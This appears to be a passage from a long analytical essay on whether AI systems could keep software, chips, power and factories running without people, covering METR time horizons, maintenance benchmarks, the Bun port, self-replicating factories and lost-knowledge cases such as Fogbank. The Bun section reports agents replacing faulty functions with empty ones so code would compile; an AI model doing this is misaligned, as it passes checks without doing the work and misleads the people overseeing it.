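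Chip makers test their products before selling them, but Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, report in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that at least ten times as many defective chips pass as the industry's targets allow. They found this for every type of computing chip in data centres, and call for better ways to detect defective chips in use and to trace wrong results back to them. AI systems that made their own chips would face the same problem, and it would probably be worse if their factories were less precise than today's.

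*On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) explains that error-correcting codes, extra bits that let hardware find and fix flipped bits, protect memory well but don't stop processors from miscalculating. Meta, Google and Alibaba have all reported such errors in processors and AI chips during normal use.

One remedy is to build a check into the arithmetic. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose a chip multiplies a grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct answer has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The columns of the first grid add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying (4, 6) by the second grid gives 62 and 72. These must match the column totals of the answer. If the chip returned 49 instead of 50, the second column would add up to 71 instead of 72, revealing the error. A similar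 check on the rows would then show which number was wrong.

For grids of 1,000 by 1,000, the two checks add only about two million multiplications to the original billion. But chips round their results, so the software has to allow for small differences and can miss small errors.

### Why working programs still need changes

Software does not wear out, and an intact copy of a program would run the same way on the same machine in fifty years. But in the 1970s the computer scientist Meir Lehman observed that a program in everyday use becomes less and less useful unless it keeps changing to match the world around it. He also observed that repeated changes make a program more complicated unless somebody works to simplify it.

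AI systems without people would have fewer reasons to change their software, but they would still have to adapt it when they replaced old sensors with different ones or ran power stations on fewer working parts. Some programs would also fail because time had passed. For example, those that store the time as a signed 32-bit count of seconds since 1970 will reach the largest number they can store on 19 January 2038.

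The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argues in *Programming as Theory Building* that such changes depend on knowledge that no program or manual contains. In his view, programmers mainly produce an understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, which he calls its theory. Someone who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why the programmers wrote it that way. They can also see how a new requirement resembles something the program already does, and so where to make the change.

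His main example is one team's compiler for a programming language. A second team wanted to extend it and received the code, full documentation and advice from the first team. In several major cases, the second team proposed patches that would have destroyed the program's simple structure, even though that structure could already do what they needed and the documentation discussed this at length. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the original team's help. About ten years on, the original design was still visible, but so many additions had been made that the design no longer served any purpose.

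Naur considers a program dead once the team that understands it breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when it needs to be changed and nobody can do so sensibly. If every programmer died, nearly all existing software would be dead in this sense, but most of it would still run.

### Whether AI systems could recover the understanding

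Naur argues that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone, because a maintainer has to recognise similarities that no set of rules can describe, just as no rules describe the likeness between two faces or tunes. This objection applies to software that follows written rules, but much less to neural networks, which learn to recognise faces from examples. The two cases he describes are good evidence that documentation often fails human readers, but they do not show that it would fail every reader.

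Some of the missing knowledge may be impossible to recover by reading. Suppose a control program never restarts a turbine within 40 minutes of stopping it. The code shows the limit but may not show whether the engineer who set it wanted the metal to cool or was working around a faulty sensor that has since been replaced. An agent could search old messages for the reason and, if it found none, try a shorter delay, at some risk to the turbine.

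AI maintainers would not retire, but they would also risk losing their understanding of a program. Without further training, what an agent learns about it lasts only in the agent's notes or saved working memory. An agent that took over a month later without these would be in much the same position as Naur's second team, with the documents but nobody to ask.

Naur thought a new team should usually throw a dead program away and solve the original problem afresh, which he expected to take no more work than reviving it. If agents can write software with little effort, AI systems could follow this advice far more often than people do. They would still need to know what the program was for and how to tell whether the new one worked.

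### What time horizons measure

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how difficult a task AI agents can finish. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has agents attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

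A horizon of a week measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gave an update with a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, the length would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

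The exact figures depend on how researchers fit the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that reasonable alternative assumptions cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

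Succeeding half the time would not be good enough for running a power grid, and trying again would only partly help. When METR tested GPT-5, a model from 2025, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model failed every attempt at about a third of them. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time.

The tasks are also simpler than real maintenance. METR made most of them self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It compares the agents to new employees who do not know the code, which leaves out the familiarity with a program that Naur considered essential. The November update included open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on these. When the models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's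 staff found none of the designs useful.

Results from real work at AI companies are lower but improving. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's own estimates of how often its agents finish research assignments without human help:

| Type of work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
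| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded in only 25% of their attempts to write software for running trained models. AI systems operating without humans would depend on this kind of software.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks such results discredit forecasts based on METR's measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because experts who know a program work much faster than the newcomers METR hires, perhaps ten times faster, so the same job counts as a shorter task. This difference in speed also supports Naur's point about how much familiarity matters.

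### Agents that build on their own changes

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because none affects the others. Software maintenance is also a series of jobs, which may be just as short, but each one changes the program that the next one starts from.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) tested 12 leading models on sequences of this kind, in which agents kept developing software they had already changed. Scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to 38.03%. Some of the fall may reflect harder work, because each step was a substantial piece of development, but errors from earlier steps also spread into later ones. *SWE-CI* (2026) gave agents more credit if their early decisions made later changes easier, and found the best models still struggled to keep code in good condition. Both tests date from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

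*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compared the two kinds of code more directly by having agents change a program that either a person or an agent had last changed. Across four models and four sets of tasks, building on an agent's code reduced success more often than building on a person's, though the effect varied. Standard measures of code quality did not explain the difference well. The clearest sign in the code was that the agents' versions behaved slightly differently from the human ones.

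The researchers expect these costs to grow over many changes, but they tested only two in a row. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) tests three in a row. For most of the later tasks, it also skips other changes that developers made in between, sometimes more than 300. An agent in this test therefore deals with only a small part of what happens to a real program.

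Whether small faults add up depends on how many the maintainer later removes. Suppose agents make 500 changes a year, one of which introduces an unnoticed fault. After 50 years the program has 50 faults. If the agents also find and fix half the faults each year, the number never rises above two. As with disks, a modest rate of repair would be enough, provided the repairs removed more faults than they introduced.

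### The port of Bun

In May 2026, AI agents translated the 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which automatically rejects many common memory errors. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time and finished in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

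For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote a translation and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw the changes without the author's reasoning and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. This is a sensible precaution against the rubber-stamping that Song and colleagues described. But the main safeguard was Bun's existing set of tests, which made more than a million checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. The new version passed all of them on six kinds of computer before Sumner accepted it.

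He had to step in several times. Early on, the agents overwrote one another's work. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. He changed their instructions, and the problem stopped within hours.

Despite the tests, the port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one case, an agent left a temporary value in the code, with an accurate and correctly placed comment that a later stage should replace it. No later agent did, so the number of long file names Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000.

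The port seems to have worked well. Sumner lists 128 old bugs that the new version fixes, and Anthropic's coding tool has used it since June. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in a copy of that tool.

Bun is weaker evidence that AI systems could revive a dead program, because its original author still held its theory. Sumner, who wrote the first version, spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate it, and the agents turned that discussion into a guide for the rest of the work. People had also built up the tests over years. Without such tests, agents could record what the old program did and check that a new version did the same. This would preserve the old program's mistakes and would not show how the program should behave when conditions changed.

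### Finishing a task and maintaining a system for years

Sumner published his account eight weeks after adopting the new code, and his team was still reviewing fixes that Claude proposed. His project and METR's tests show whether agents can finish a task, and the maintenance tests cover short sequences of changes. None of these shows whether agents could keep a system working for ten years on their own. Nobody could have measured that yet, because agents able to do this much work have existed for only a short time.

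Evidence about continuous operation is limited. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of their assignments to monitor training runs, but people were there to handle the rest. In TerraLingua, the creative populations wrote the most notes and died out first, which suggests that agents can do well at a task and still fail at upkeep.

Researchers could speed up part of a longer test by giving agents ten years of recorded software changes in a few weeks, though this would not make the machines age faster. A more realistic test would put agents in sole charge of a working data centre's software for several years, with engineers on call who recorded every time they had to step in.

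## Repairing and replacing the machines

Even well-maintained software stops when its hardware fails. AI systems without people would need machines that could repair and replace other machines, and eventually each other. No existing industry does this without human workers, but mathematicians and engineers have studied the problem since the 1940s.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. His design has four parts. A constructor builds any machine whose description it receives, a copier duplicates descriptions, and a controller runs the other two in the right order. The fourth part is a description of the other three, stored on something like a tape.

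The controller first gives the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the tape, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

Von Neumann's machine uses its tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a text to copy without interpreting it. This avoids an endless regress in which a complete description of the machine would seem to need a description of itself, and so on. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) points out that living cells do much the same. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins and, in a separate step, copies the DNA for its offspring.

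Von Neumann proved that the scheme works in a simplified world, an endless grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states. He described a physical version only informally. That machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks whether it is the part specified on the tape, throws it back if not, and joins the right ones together.

Von Neumann's machine draws ready-made parts from the sea around it, and these parts are already fairly complex. The more complex they are, the less the machine has to do to reproduce. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. It "reproduces", but somebody else has done nearly all the work. If the parts are motors and computer chips, von Neumann's machine only assembles them, and his theory leaves out the industry that makes them.

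In 2025, engineers at Columbia University demonstrated what they called robot metabolism, a modest physical version of the sea of parts. Their robots consist of bars that lengthen, shorten and join magnetically at the ends. A pyramid of six bars picked up a seventh and used it as a walking stick, which let it move downhill about two-thirds faster. Robots like these might one day replace their own broken limbs. But every bar came with its motors, battery and electronics built in, so the experiment tested only assembly, not the manufacture of parts.

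### Who repairs the repairer

If a robot repairs the pumps, something has to repair the robot, something else has to repair that, and so on.

Von Neumann's grid machines could not easily avoid this problem because they had almost no way to inspect one another. A machine that met a damaged neighbour could not find out which squares were in the wrong state. Later designs by the computer scientist Richard Laing removed this limit. In one of them, two machines take turns reading each other's structure and building a duplicate. The same arrangement would end the repair regress, because each machine could repair the other as long as they did not both fail at once.

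Starting in the late 1950s, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen asked how organisms renew their own parts. In his account, metabolism uses enzymes to turn food into the materials of the cell. Enzymes break down, so a repair process makes new ones from those materials. The repair process also breaks down, and a further process to renew it would need renewing too. Rosen proposed that the products of metabolism can renew the repair process. In symbols, metabolism is a function *f* that turns inputs A into products B, and repair is a function Φ that turns B into fresh *f*. Under a certain mathematical condition, a member of B can act as a third function, which turns *f* into fresh Φ. The cell still takes in food and energy, but it makes everything that carries out its metabolism and repair.

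Rosen later argued that no machine could be organised in this way. Critics dispute his proof, and industry as a whole seems to be becoming a counterexample, since machine tools already produce the parts of machine tools. But industry still depends on people to help make those parts.

Repairing the robots that repair other robots also takes less labour than it seems to. Suppose 1,000 working robots each break down once every 100 hours, and another robot needs 10 hours to fix each one. This keeps 100 repair robots busy. Those 100 need 10 more to repair them, and the 10 need one more, for a total of about 111 repair robots. In general, if *x* is the repair time divided by the time between breakdowns, each working robot needs *x*/(1 − *x*) repairers. At *x* = 0.5, half of all the robots are repairers, and at *x* = 1 no number is enough. The calculation counts only labour and assumes that the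 repairers never run out of spare parts.

### What an industry has to supply for itself

Closure is the share of an industry's needs that it can meet itself. Freitas and Gilbreath divide it into three kinds. Matter closure means the system can turn raw materials into every part it contains. Energy closure means it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do so. Information closure means it can direct the whole process without instructions from engineers elsewhere.

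A closed system in this sense can take in ore and sunlight from outside, provided that it collects them itself. It must also be able to make every part it needs, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. A workshop that can produce one good bearing a month is too slow if its machines wear out two a month.

Designers would look for gaps in what the factory can make and fill each one with a new machine, whose own parts may create further gaps. Whether this process ends depends on how many new kinds of part are needed, on average, to make each kind. If a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part and making each kind requires an average of 0.5 new kinds, the total settles at 2,000. With an average of 0.9, it settles at 10,000, and with an average of one or more, it grows without end.

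The world's factories together make every kind of machine they use, so the list of machines needed is finite. Freitas and Zachary (1981) add that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

### The hundred-ton factory on the Moon

The most detailed early attempt at such a set came from a 1980 NASA summer study. Its organisers had meant to avoid self-replication because it was too controversial. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted in the third week that somebody look at it, and four participants broke away to form their own team.

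In one design, a spacecraft would land a "seed" of about 100 metric tons on the Moon. Working without people, the seed would lay a floor, unfold into a disc 120 metres across, and then produce 100 tons of its own components a year.

| Part of the seed | Job | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | Tell mobile robots where they are | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into floor slabs with focused sunlight | 12 |
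| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level the ground | 4.4 |
| Chemical plant | Extracts useful elements from the soil | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication plant | Casts and cuts parts, makes electronics | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and vehicles | Store, carry and fit together the parts | 2.1–3.2 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | Install new machines and mend old ones | 4 |
| Central computer | Directs the work | 2.2 |
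| Solar roof | Supplies electricity | 22 |
| Total | | 63–146 |

The team had chosen 100 tons as a trial figure, partly because it matched the payload of about four Apollo landings, so the agreement with the total is weaker evidence than it looks. Fabrication has the widest relative range in the table, and it is also where a factory is most likely to fall short. The low estimate for the whole fabrication plant, 137 kilograms, cannot include electronics, because the team gave a separate figure of 3 tons for those.

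Information was much less of a burden. The team estimated that describing the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory card today. This figure covers the description that von Neumann's machine would carry on its tape, but not any know-how that nobody has written down.

After a year of setting up, the seed would double every working year. Ten working years after landing, there would be the equivalent of 512 seeds. If all the machines helped to build each new one, there would be more than 12,000, producing 1.2 million tons a year. The team allowed two calendar years for every working year.

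To find out whether lunar soil contained the right elements, the team calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery. For any one element, this extraction ratio is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the plant manages to recover, which the team took to be 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil, so a machine that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram for its iron. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million. If the same machine were 1% copper, it would need about 750 kilograms. The scarcest element sets the total.

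The seed used only 18 elements, and full materials closure would take 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of machinery. A factory using the 84-element mix of 1970s American industry would need 2,984 kilograms. Every version reached 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms, so nearly all the digging would be for the last 10%. AI systems on Earth would have an easier time, since typical copper ore is hundreds of times richer in copper than lunar soil.

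A system that has all the necessary elements may still be unable to make every part. Earlier studies of space factories that did not have to copy themselves had estimated that 90–96% closure was achievable. Engineers called the remaining 4–10%, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, "vitamin parts" because a system needs them in small amounts but cannot make them. The summer study concluded that full closure was possible in principle but that importing these parts would be more practical in the near term.

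Frosch said in 1979 that the technology for a replicating factory existed and that development might take a decade or so, but NASA's next leadership decided not to fund it. The study therefore gives a reasoned outline but no test of whether the parts would have worked together. Freitas and Zachary also describe plans by the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC for a factory in which robots would make robots. It would still need about 100 supervisory staff when it opened and 200 people after five years of expansion, less than a tenth of the number that an ordinary factory with the same output would need.

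### Starting with cruder machines

The first factory need not copy itself. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes landing a smaller set of machines that would make worse ones, and improving from there. The first load would weigh about 7.7 tons and include excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers, a machine that makes solar cells, and three humanoid robots that people on Earth would control.

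This equipment is too limited to reproduce itself. The alloys it could make from lunar soil would be poor, so its products would have to be 2.5 times as heavy to be strong enough. Metzger and colleagues compare the result to the machinery of the 1700s and expect each generation to advance until the lunar industry catches up with Earth's.

| Generation | New local products | Electronics from Earth |
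|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines |
| 2 | The same, in larger amounts | Boxes of electronics |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, simple electrical components | Boxes of electronics |
| 3 | Circuit boards and casings | Chips |
| 4 | Large machines, including those that print chips | Chips |
| 5 | Chips | About 1% of all electronics |
| 6 | Everything | None |

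In the model, with generations two years apart, factories running at half speed need only 12 tons from Earth in total and end with 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. At full speed, they need 41 tons and end with up to 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 robots.

These results come from a spreadsheet and depend strongly on printing speed. The main cases assume that each printer produces half a kilogram an hour, but commercial printers managed 0.10 to 0.15. At that lower speed, each generation of machines might have to run for ten years to produce the next. Metzger and colleagues think casting many parts in printed moulds would solve this, and it probably would for brackets and pump housings.

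Making chips is harder. The model allows 80 tons of construction equipment and 10 tons of metal for the buildings where chip-making would start, but it doesn't list the parts of a chip-printing machine or explain how to make them. It relies on robots becoming good enough, within a couple of decades, to build these machines as easily as people do. Until then, chips, operators and advice would come from Earth.

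A machine society that lost its best factories might first return to simpler technology. It could make chips with coarse features, which are good enough to control a pump or an excavator but might not be good enough to run a large AI model. The society could then keep its machinery running but lose the AI systems capable of improving it.

### Why 96% is not nearly enough

A system that makes 96% of its own mass must still import the other 4%. These imports are a minor problem while the system is small, but they grow with it.

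| Closure by mass | Imports for 1,000 tons of new machinery | Imports for 1 million tons |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 tons | 100,000 tons |
| 96% | 40 tons | 40,000 tons |
| 99% | 10 tons | 10,000 tons |
| 99.9% | 1 ton | 1,000 tons |

Metzger and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. If the lunar industry made everything except computer chips, launching the chips alone would become too expensive within a few decades.

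AI systems that outlived people could not import anything, but they might inherit a store of vitamin parts. Suppose they have 1,000 tons of these parts and a 100-ton industry that doubles in mass every year at 96% closure. The store is enough for 25,000 tons of new machinery, which the industry would build in about eight years. A store ten times as large would last only three more years.

An industry that stopped growing would use up its reserve more slowly, but the reserve would still run out. If an industry with a million tons of equipment replaces 5% of it each year, it needs 50,000 tons of new equipment annually. At 96% closure, it could make all but 2,000 tons of that itself and would have to take the rest from the reserve. A reserve of 40,000 tons would be gone in 20 years.

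Wear also limits how large an industry can become. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, writes the balance as

dK/dt = P − δK

where K is the working equipment, P is the amount of new equipment that comes into service each year, and δ is the fraction that retires for good. When P equals δK, growth stops. A factory that adds 1,000 tons a year and loses 5% of its stock can therefore never exceed 20,000 tons. Turyshev is concerned with human settlements in space, and finds the effect there too. In his reference case, retirement stretches the time needed to build a settlement from 9 years to about 13 at 3,000 tons a year. At 1,000 tons a year, the settlement never reaches its planned size.

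In his example of partial closure through local manufacturing, a pilot plant that takes three years to start up and then makes 100 tons of equipment a year cuts deliveries over ten years from 1,000 tons to 419. That is a large saving, but the plant would be of no lasting use to a settlement without a supplier.

Counting by mass also doesn't show which parts are missing. Turyshev notes that structural material can't replace a missing sensor or catalyst. A machine that is 99.9% complete by mass won't work if it lacks its control chip.

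### How long AI chips last

Chips are among the hardest parts of a data centre to replace. If they last six years on average, the middle of AI Impacts' estimate, and a working chip is equally likely to fail in every year of use, the share still working after *t* years is e^(−t/6). That is 19% after ten years and under 4% after twenty.

Meta reported that a cluster of 16,384 AI chips had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days while training its Llama 3 model in 2024. It attributed 148 of these to faulty chips and 72 to the memory attached to them. If each of those 220 events had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed per year, and at that rate about 40% would still be working after ten years. The real rate of permanent loss may have been lower, since a chip can cause a crash and work again after a restart. But the chips were fairly new, and 54 days is too short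 to show how they age.

Assuming a constant failure rate could be too optimistic, because chips age. If most wore out at around six years, very few would reach ten. Running them cooler and more slowly would probably help, as would keeping some switched off as spares. With an average life of six years, keeping a fleet at full strength for ten years would take about 1.7 spare chips for each one in use.

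Even without spares, moving chips between machines could keep many more servers running. Suppose a model needs all eight chips in a server, and each chip has a 0.19 chance of lasting ten years. The chance that all eight original chips last that long is 0.19 to the eighth power, or about one in 600,000. If robots gathered the working chips into complete sets, nearly a fifth of the servers could still run. This is much simpler than making a chip, and it could give a machine society an extra decade or more.

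### From quartz to a finished chip

To keep replacing their chips indefinitely, AI systems would have to run a long chain of industries. The chain begins with quartz, which furnaces turn into silicon using carbon. Chemical plants convert the silicon into a gas and purify it, and reactors turn the gas back into a solid with almost no foreign atoms. Crystal growers melt the purified silicon in a crucible, draw out a single large crystal and saw it into wafers. The crucible is made of exceptionally pure quartz, much of which comes from one district in North Carolina.

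A chip factory then adds, etches and cleans thin layers on each wafer in hundreds of steps. Lithography machines print the pattern for each layer with light. For the finest patterns, factories use machines from the Dutch company ASML, each of which weighs more than the lunar seed. These machines fire a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. The hot tin gives off extreme ultraviolet light, and exceptionally smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss focus it onto the wafer.

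A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of memory chips, made in other factories, on a shared base with thousands of tiny connections. The base sits on a board whose insulating layers come mostly from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto. The assembled processor needs a power supply, a cooling system and a network before it can run anything.

Losing any one of these suppliers might stop chip production, and stockpiles would protect against some losses better than others. Wafers keep for years, but the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography generally spoil within about a year. AI systems that could choose would therefore do better to store finished chips than the materials for making new ones.

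Using older chip designs would shorten the supply chain. Factories made useful processors for decades without extreme ultraviolet light, and they still print many control chips with simpler equipment. A society that accepted slower chips would need more of them, and more electricity, to do the same amount of computation.

### Power without operators

Power grids already balance supply and demand automatically from second to second, so the electricity would not go off the moment the operators disappeared. How long each power station kept running would then depend on its fuel supply and on faults. Gas-fired stations depend on pipelines and compressors that people run. Coal stations may have weeks of coal in the yard, but something has to keep moving it to the boiler and clearing away the ash. Nuclear reactors would shut down automatically once the grid became unstable. Hydroelectric stations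 would probably last longest, until debris blocked an intake or a bearing overheated.

The Roko Report's figure of about a week before data centres start to overheat remains a guess, because nobody has tested how long a national grid runs without staff. A single accident could make the grid fail sooner, and nobody would be trimming the trees near power lines. In August 2003, about 50 million people lost power after overgrown trees touched lines in Ohio while a software fault had disabled the operators' alarms.

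If grid power failed, a data centre's batteries would typically power it for the minutes until its diesel generators started, and the generators would have fuel for perhaps a day or a few days. A site with its own solar panels and large batteries could last much longer, but the inverters that convert the panels' current often fail after 10 to 15 years, and the batteries lose capacity over a similar period.

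A Microsoft experiment suggests that computers can run unattended for a few years if they have power. From 2018 to 2020, the company ran a sealed data centre on the seabed off Orkney, where no technician could reach it. It reported that the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of comparable ones on land, probably because the container held dry nitrogen and no one was there to jostle the equipment. But the electricity came by cable from a grid that people were running, and no one repaired or replaced the servers that failed.

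### Robots that could do the repairs

Repairs inside a data centre are among the easier jobs for a robot. The floor is flat, the racks are identical, and staff usually swap a faulty unit instead of mending it. Machines in tape libraries have fetched and loaded cartridges for decades, though a person opens the cabinet when the gripper jams. They work because engineers designed the cartridge, the shelf and the gripper to fit one another. Engineers could design the servers, cables and robots of a future data centre together in the same way, and include a spare robot that could mend the others.

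Mines, chemical plants and power lines are not ordered in this way, so the dispute between Cotra and Lee over robots' minds and bodies matters more there. Lee's doubts are mainly about touch. He says dancing, though hard for people, is fairly easy for robots because it is mostly physics. A human palm and fingers have about 17,000 touch receptors, which signal slipping and pressure before a person consciously notices. Robots cannot yet record these signals, according to the essay by Rodney Brooks that Collier recalled.

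Much repair work may not need all this. A technician who changes a filter or tightens a bolt with a torque wrench gets most of the necessary information from the tool. Tools help less with finding a cross-threaded screw by feel or a hairline crack behind a pipe. As Cotra expects, greater intelligence would help robots do more with poor hands. AI systems could also design new equipment that robots could service, but they would still inherit a lot of old equipment with screws that are awkward to handle.

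Balance is another weakness of humanoid robots. Brooks also warns in the essay that they can fall over and hurt people. Without people, the risk would be to equipment, since a heavy robot that fell could wreck itself or the machine it was repairing. Wheeled robots would be safer in a data centre, but they couldn't climb ladders.

Cotra and Lee come closest to agreeing about production. Cotra asks whether, once everyone accepted that the robots' bodies were as good as people's, it would be right to extrapolate from output doubling each year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. Lee agrees with regard to manufacturing costs. At that rate, annual output would pass a million robots after ten years and a billion after twenty.

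In a steady state, the number of robots at work equals yearly production multiplied by average working life. A million robots a year would give a workforce of 10 million if each robot lasted ten years, but only about 19,000 if each lasted a week and nobody could repair it. Replaceable joints and motors would make the workforce much larger, provided the robots could make and fit these parts.

Cotra would like to see a graph with lines for the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoid robots manufactured. Lee's worry is a reason to add a third line for the average number of hours a robot works before it needs help from a person. A breakdown would not count as needing help if another robot fixed it with parts that robots had made.

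## Rebuilding lost capabilities

If every machine that could repair chip equipment stopped at once, AI systems would have to recover the skill from manuals, stored files and the idle equipment. People have tried to recover lost skills this way on a smaller scale, and often found that records that looked complete lacked something essential.

### A laser that failed when built from instructions

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed physicists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first run it in early 1968 but kept it secret for two years (Collins 1974, *The TEA Set*). The laser sends electrical pulses through carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. At that pressure, a current tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly, so the designers made the pulses too short for an arc to form.

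Copying it should have been easy. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, mostly for items any laser laboratory would already own. Someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Journals had published good instructions for building the laser, but everyone who used only these failed. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins says that builders with only a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor, a heavy component that stores charge, on the bench. The wire from the capacitor to the top electrode was then too long. Its extra inductance slowed changes in the current, and the laser would not work. Physicists who had visited a laboratory with a working laser knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

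*Collins*, a web page on Collins's work, quotes his finding that nobody succeeded in building the laser by learning from a "middle man" who had not built one. Visiting the right laboratory was an easy remedy, but it depended on somebody still having a working laser.

Collins argues that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to write down. To do algebra, for instance, a student has to know that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in print, but not necessarily in two different equations. Language models weaken this example, because they have learned to use such symbols without anyone listing the rules. The length of a wire is even easier to record, and a photograph of it beside a ruler might have been enough. The researchers left it out because they didn't realise it mattered.

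The Canadian team had no working laser to visit, so contact with experts cannot have been strictly necessary. This contact saved the other laboratories from repeating the discovery.

### Fogbank

In 2000 the US National Nuclear Security Administration needed more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish the W76 submarine missile warhead. It had last made Fogbank for the W76 in the 1980s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, says that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities.

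The agency was confident because it had made the material before. According to GAO, the agency's own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against expecting a process to work again just because it had worked in the past.

The agency's plan allowed two years of practice in a new factory, but the factory opened about a year late. It also stopped work at the pilot plant for a time to pay for other programmes. In March 2007 it found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to solve them by September, when the first refurbished warhead was due, and that warhead was finished a year late.

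Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their Fogbank was purer than the original and lacked an impurity the warhead needed, according to a Los Alamos article summarised in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The old purification method had happened to leave this impurity in, and nobody had documented or controlled it. Once the engineers understood this, they worked out how much was necessary and added it deliberately.

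The retired staff might not have been able to help here, since they had probably never known that the impurity mattered. An expert on the laser could at least show a visitor the right arrangement, but some of the "knowledge" needed to make Fogbank existed only in how the old equipment and ingredients behaved.

NNSA disputed the auditors' account. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied losing the recipe. It said it had needed to recreate the production capacity from scratch, and that the loss of experienced staff made this harder. The agency had an obvious interest in this version, but the two accounts are partly compatible. Engineers had enough of the recipe to follow it, but doing so did not produce usable Fogbank.

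GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, not counting the planned cost of the new factory. Of this, $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to developing a substitute material, and $24 million to keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice. The agency recovering the material also had working laboratories, commercial suppliers and old warheads that contained the original, but it still took about eight years to recover this one material.

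### Whether the world could uninvent nuclear weapons

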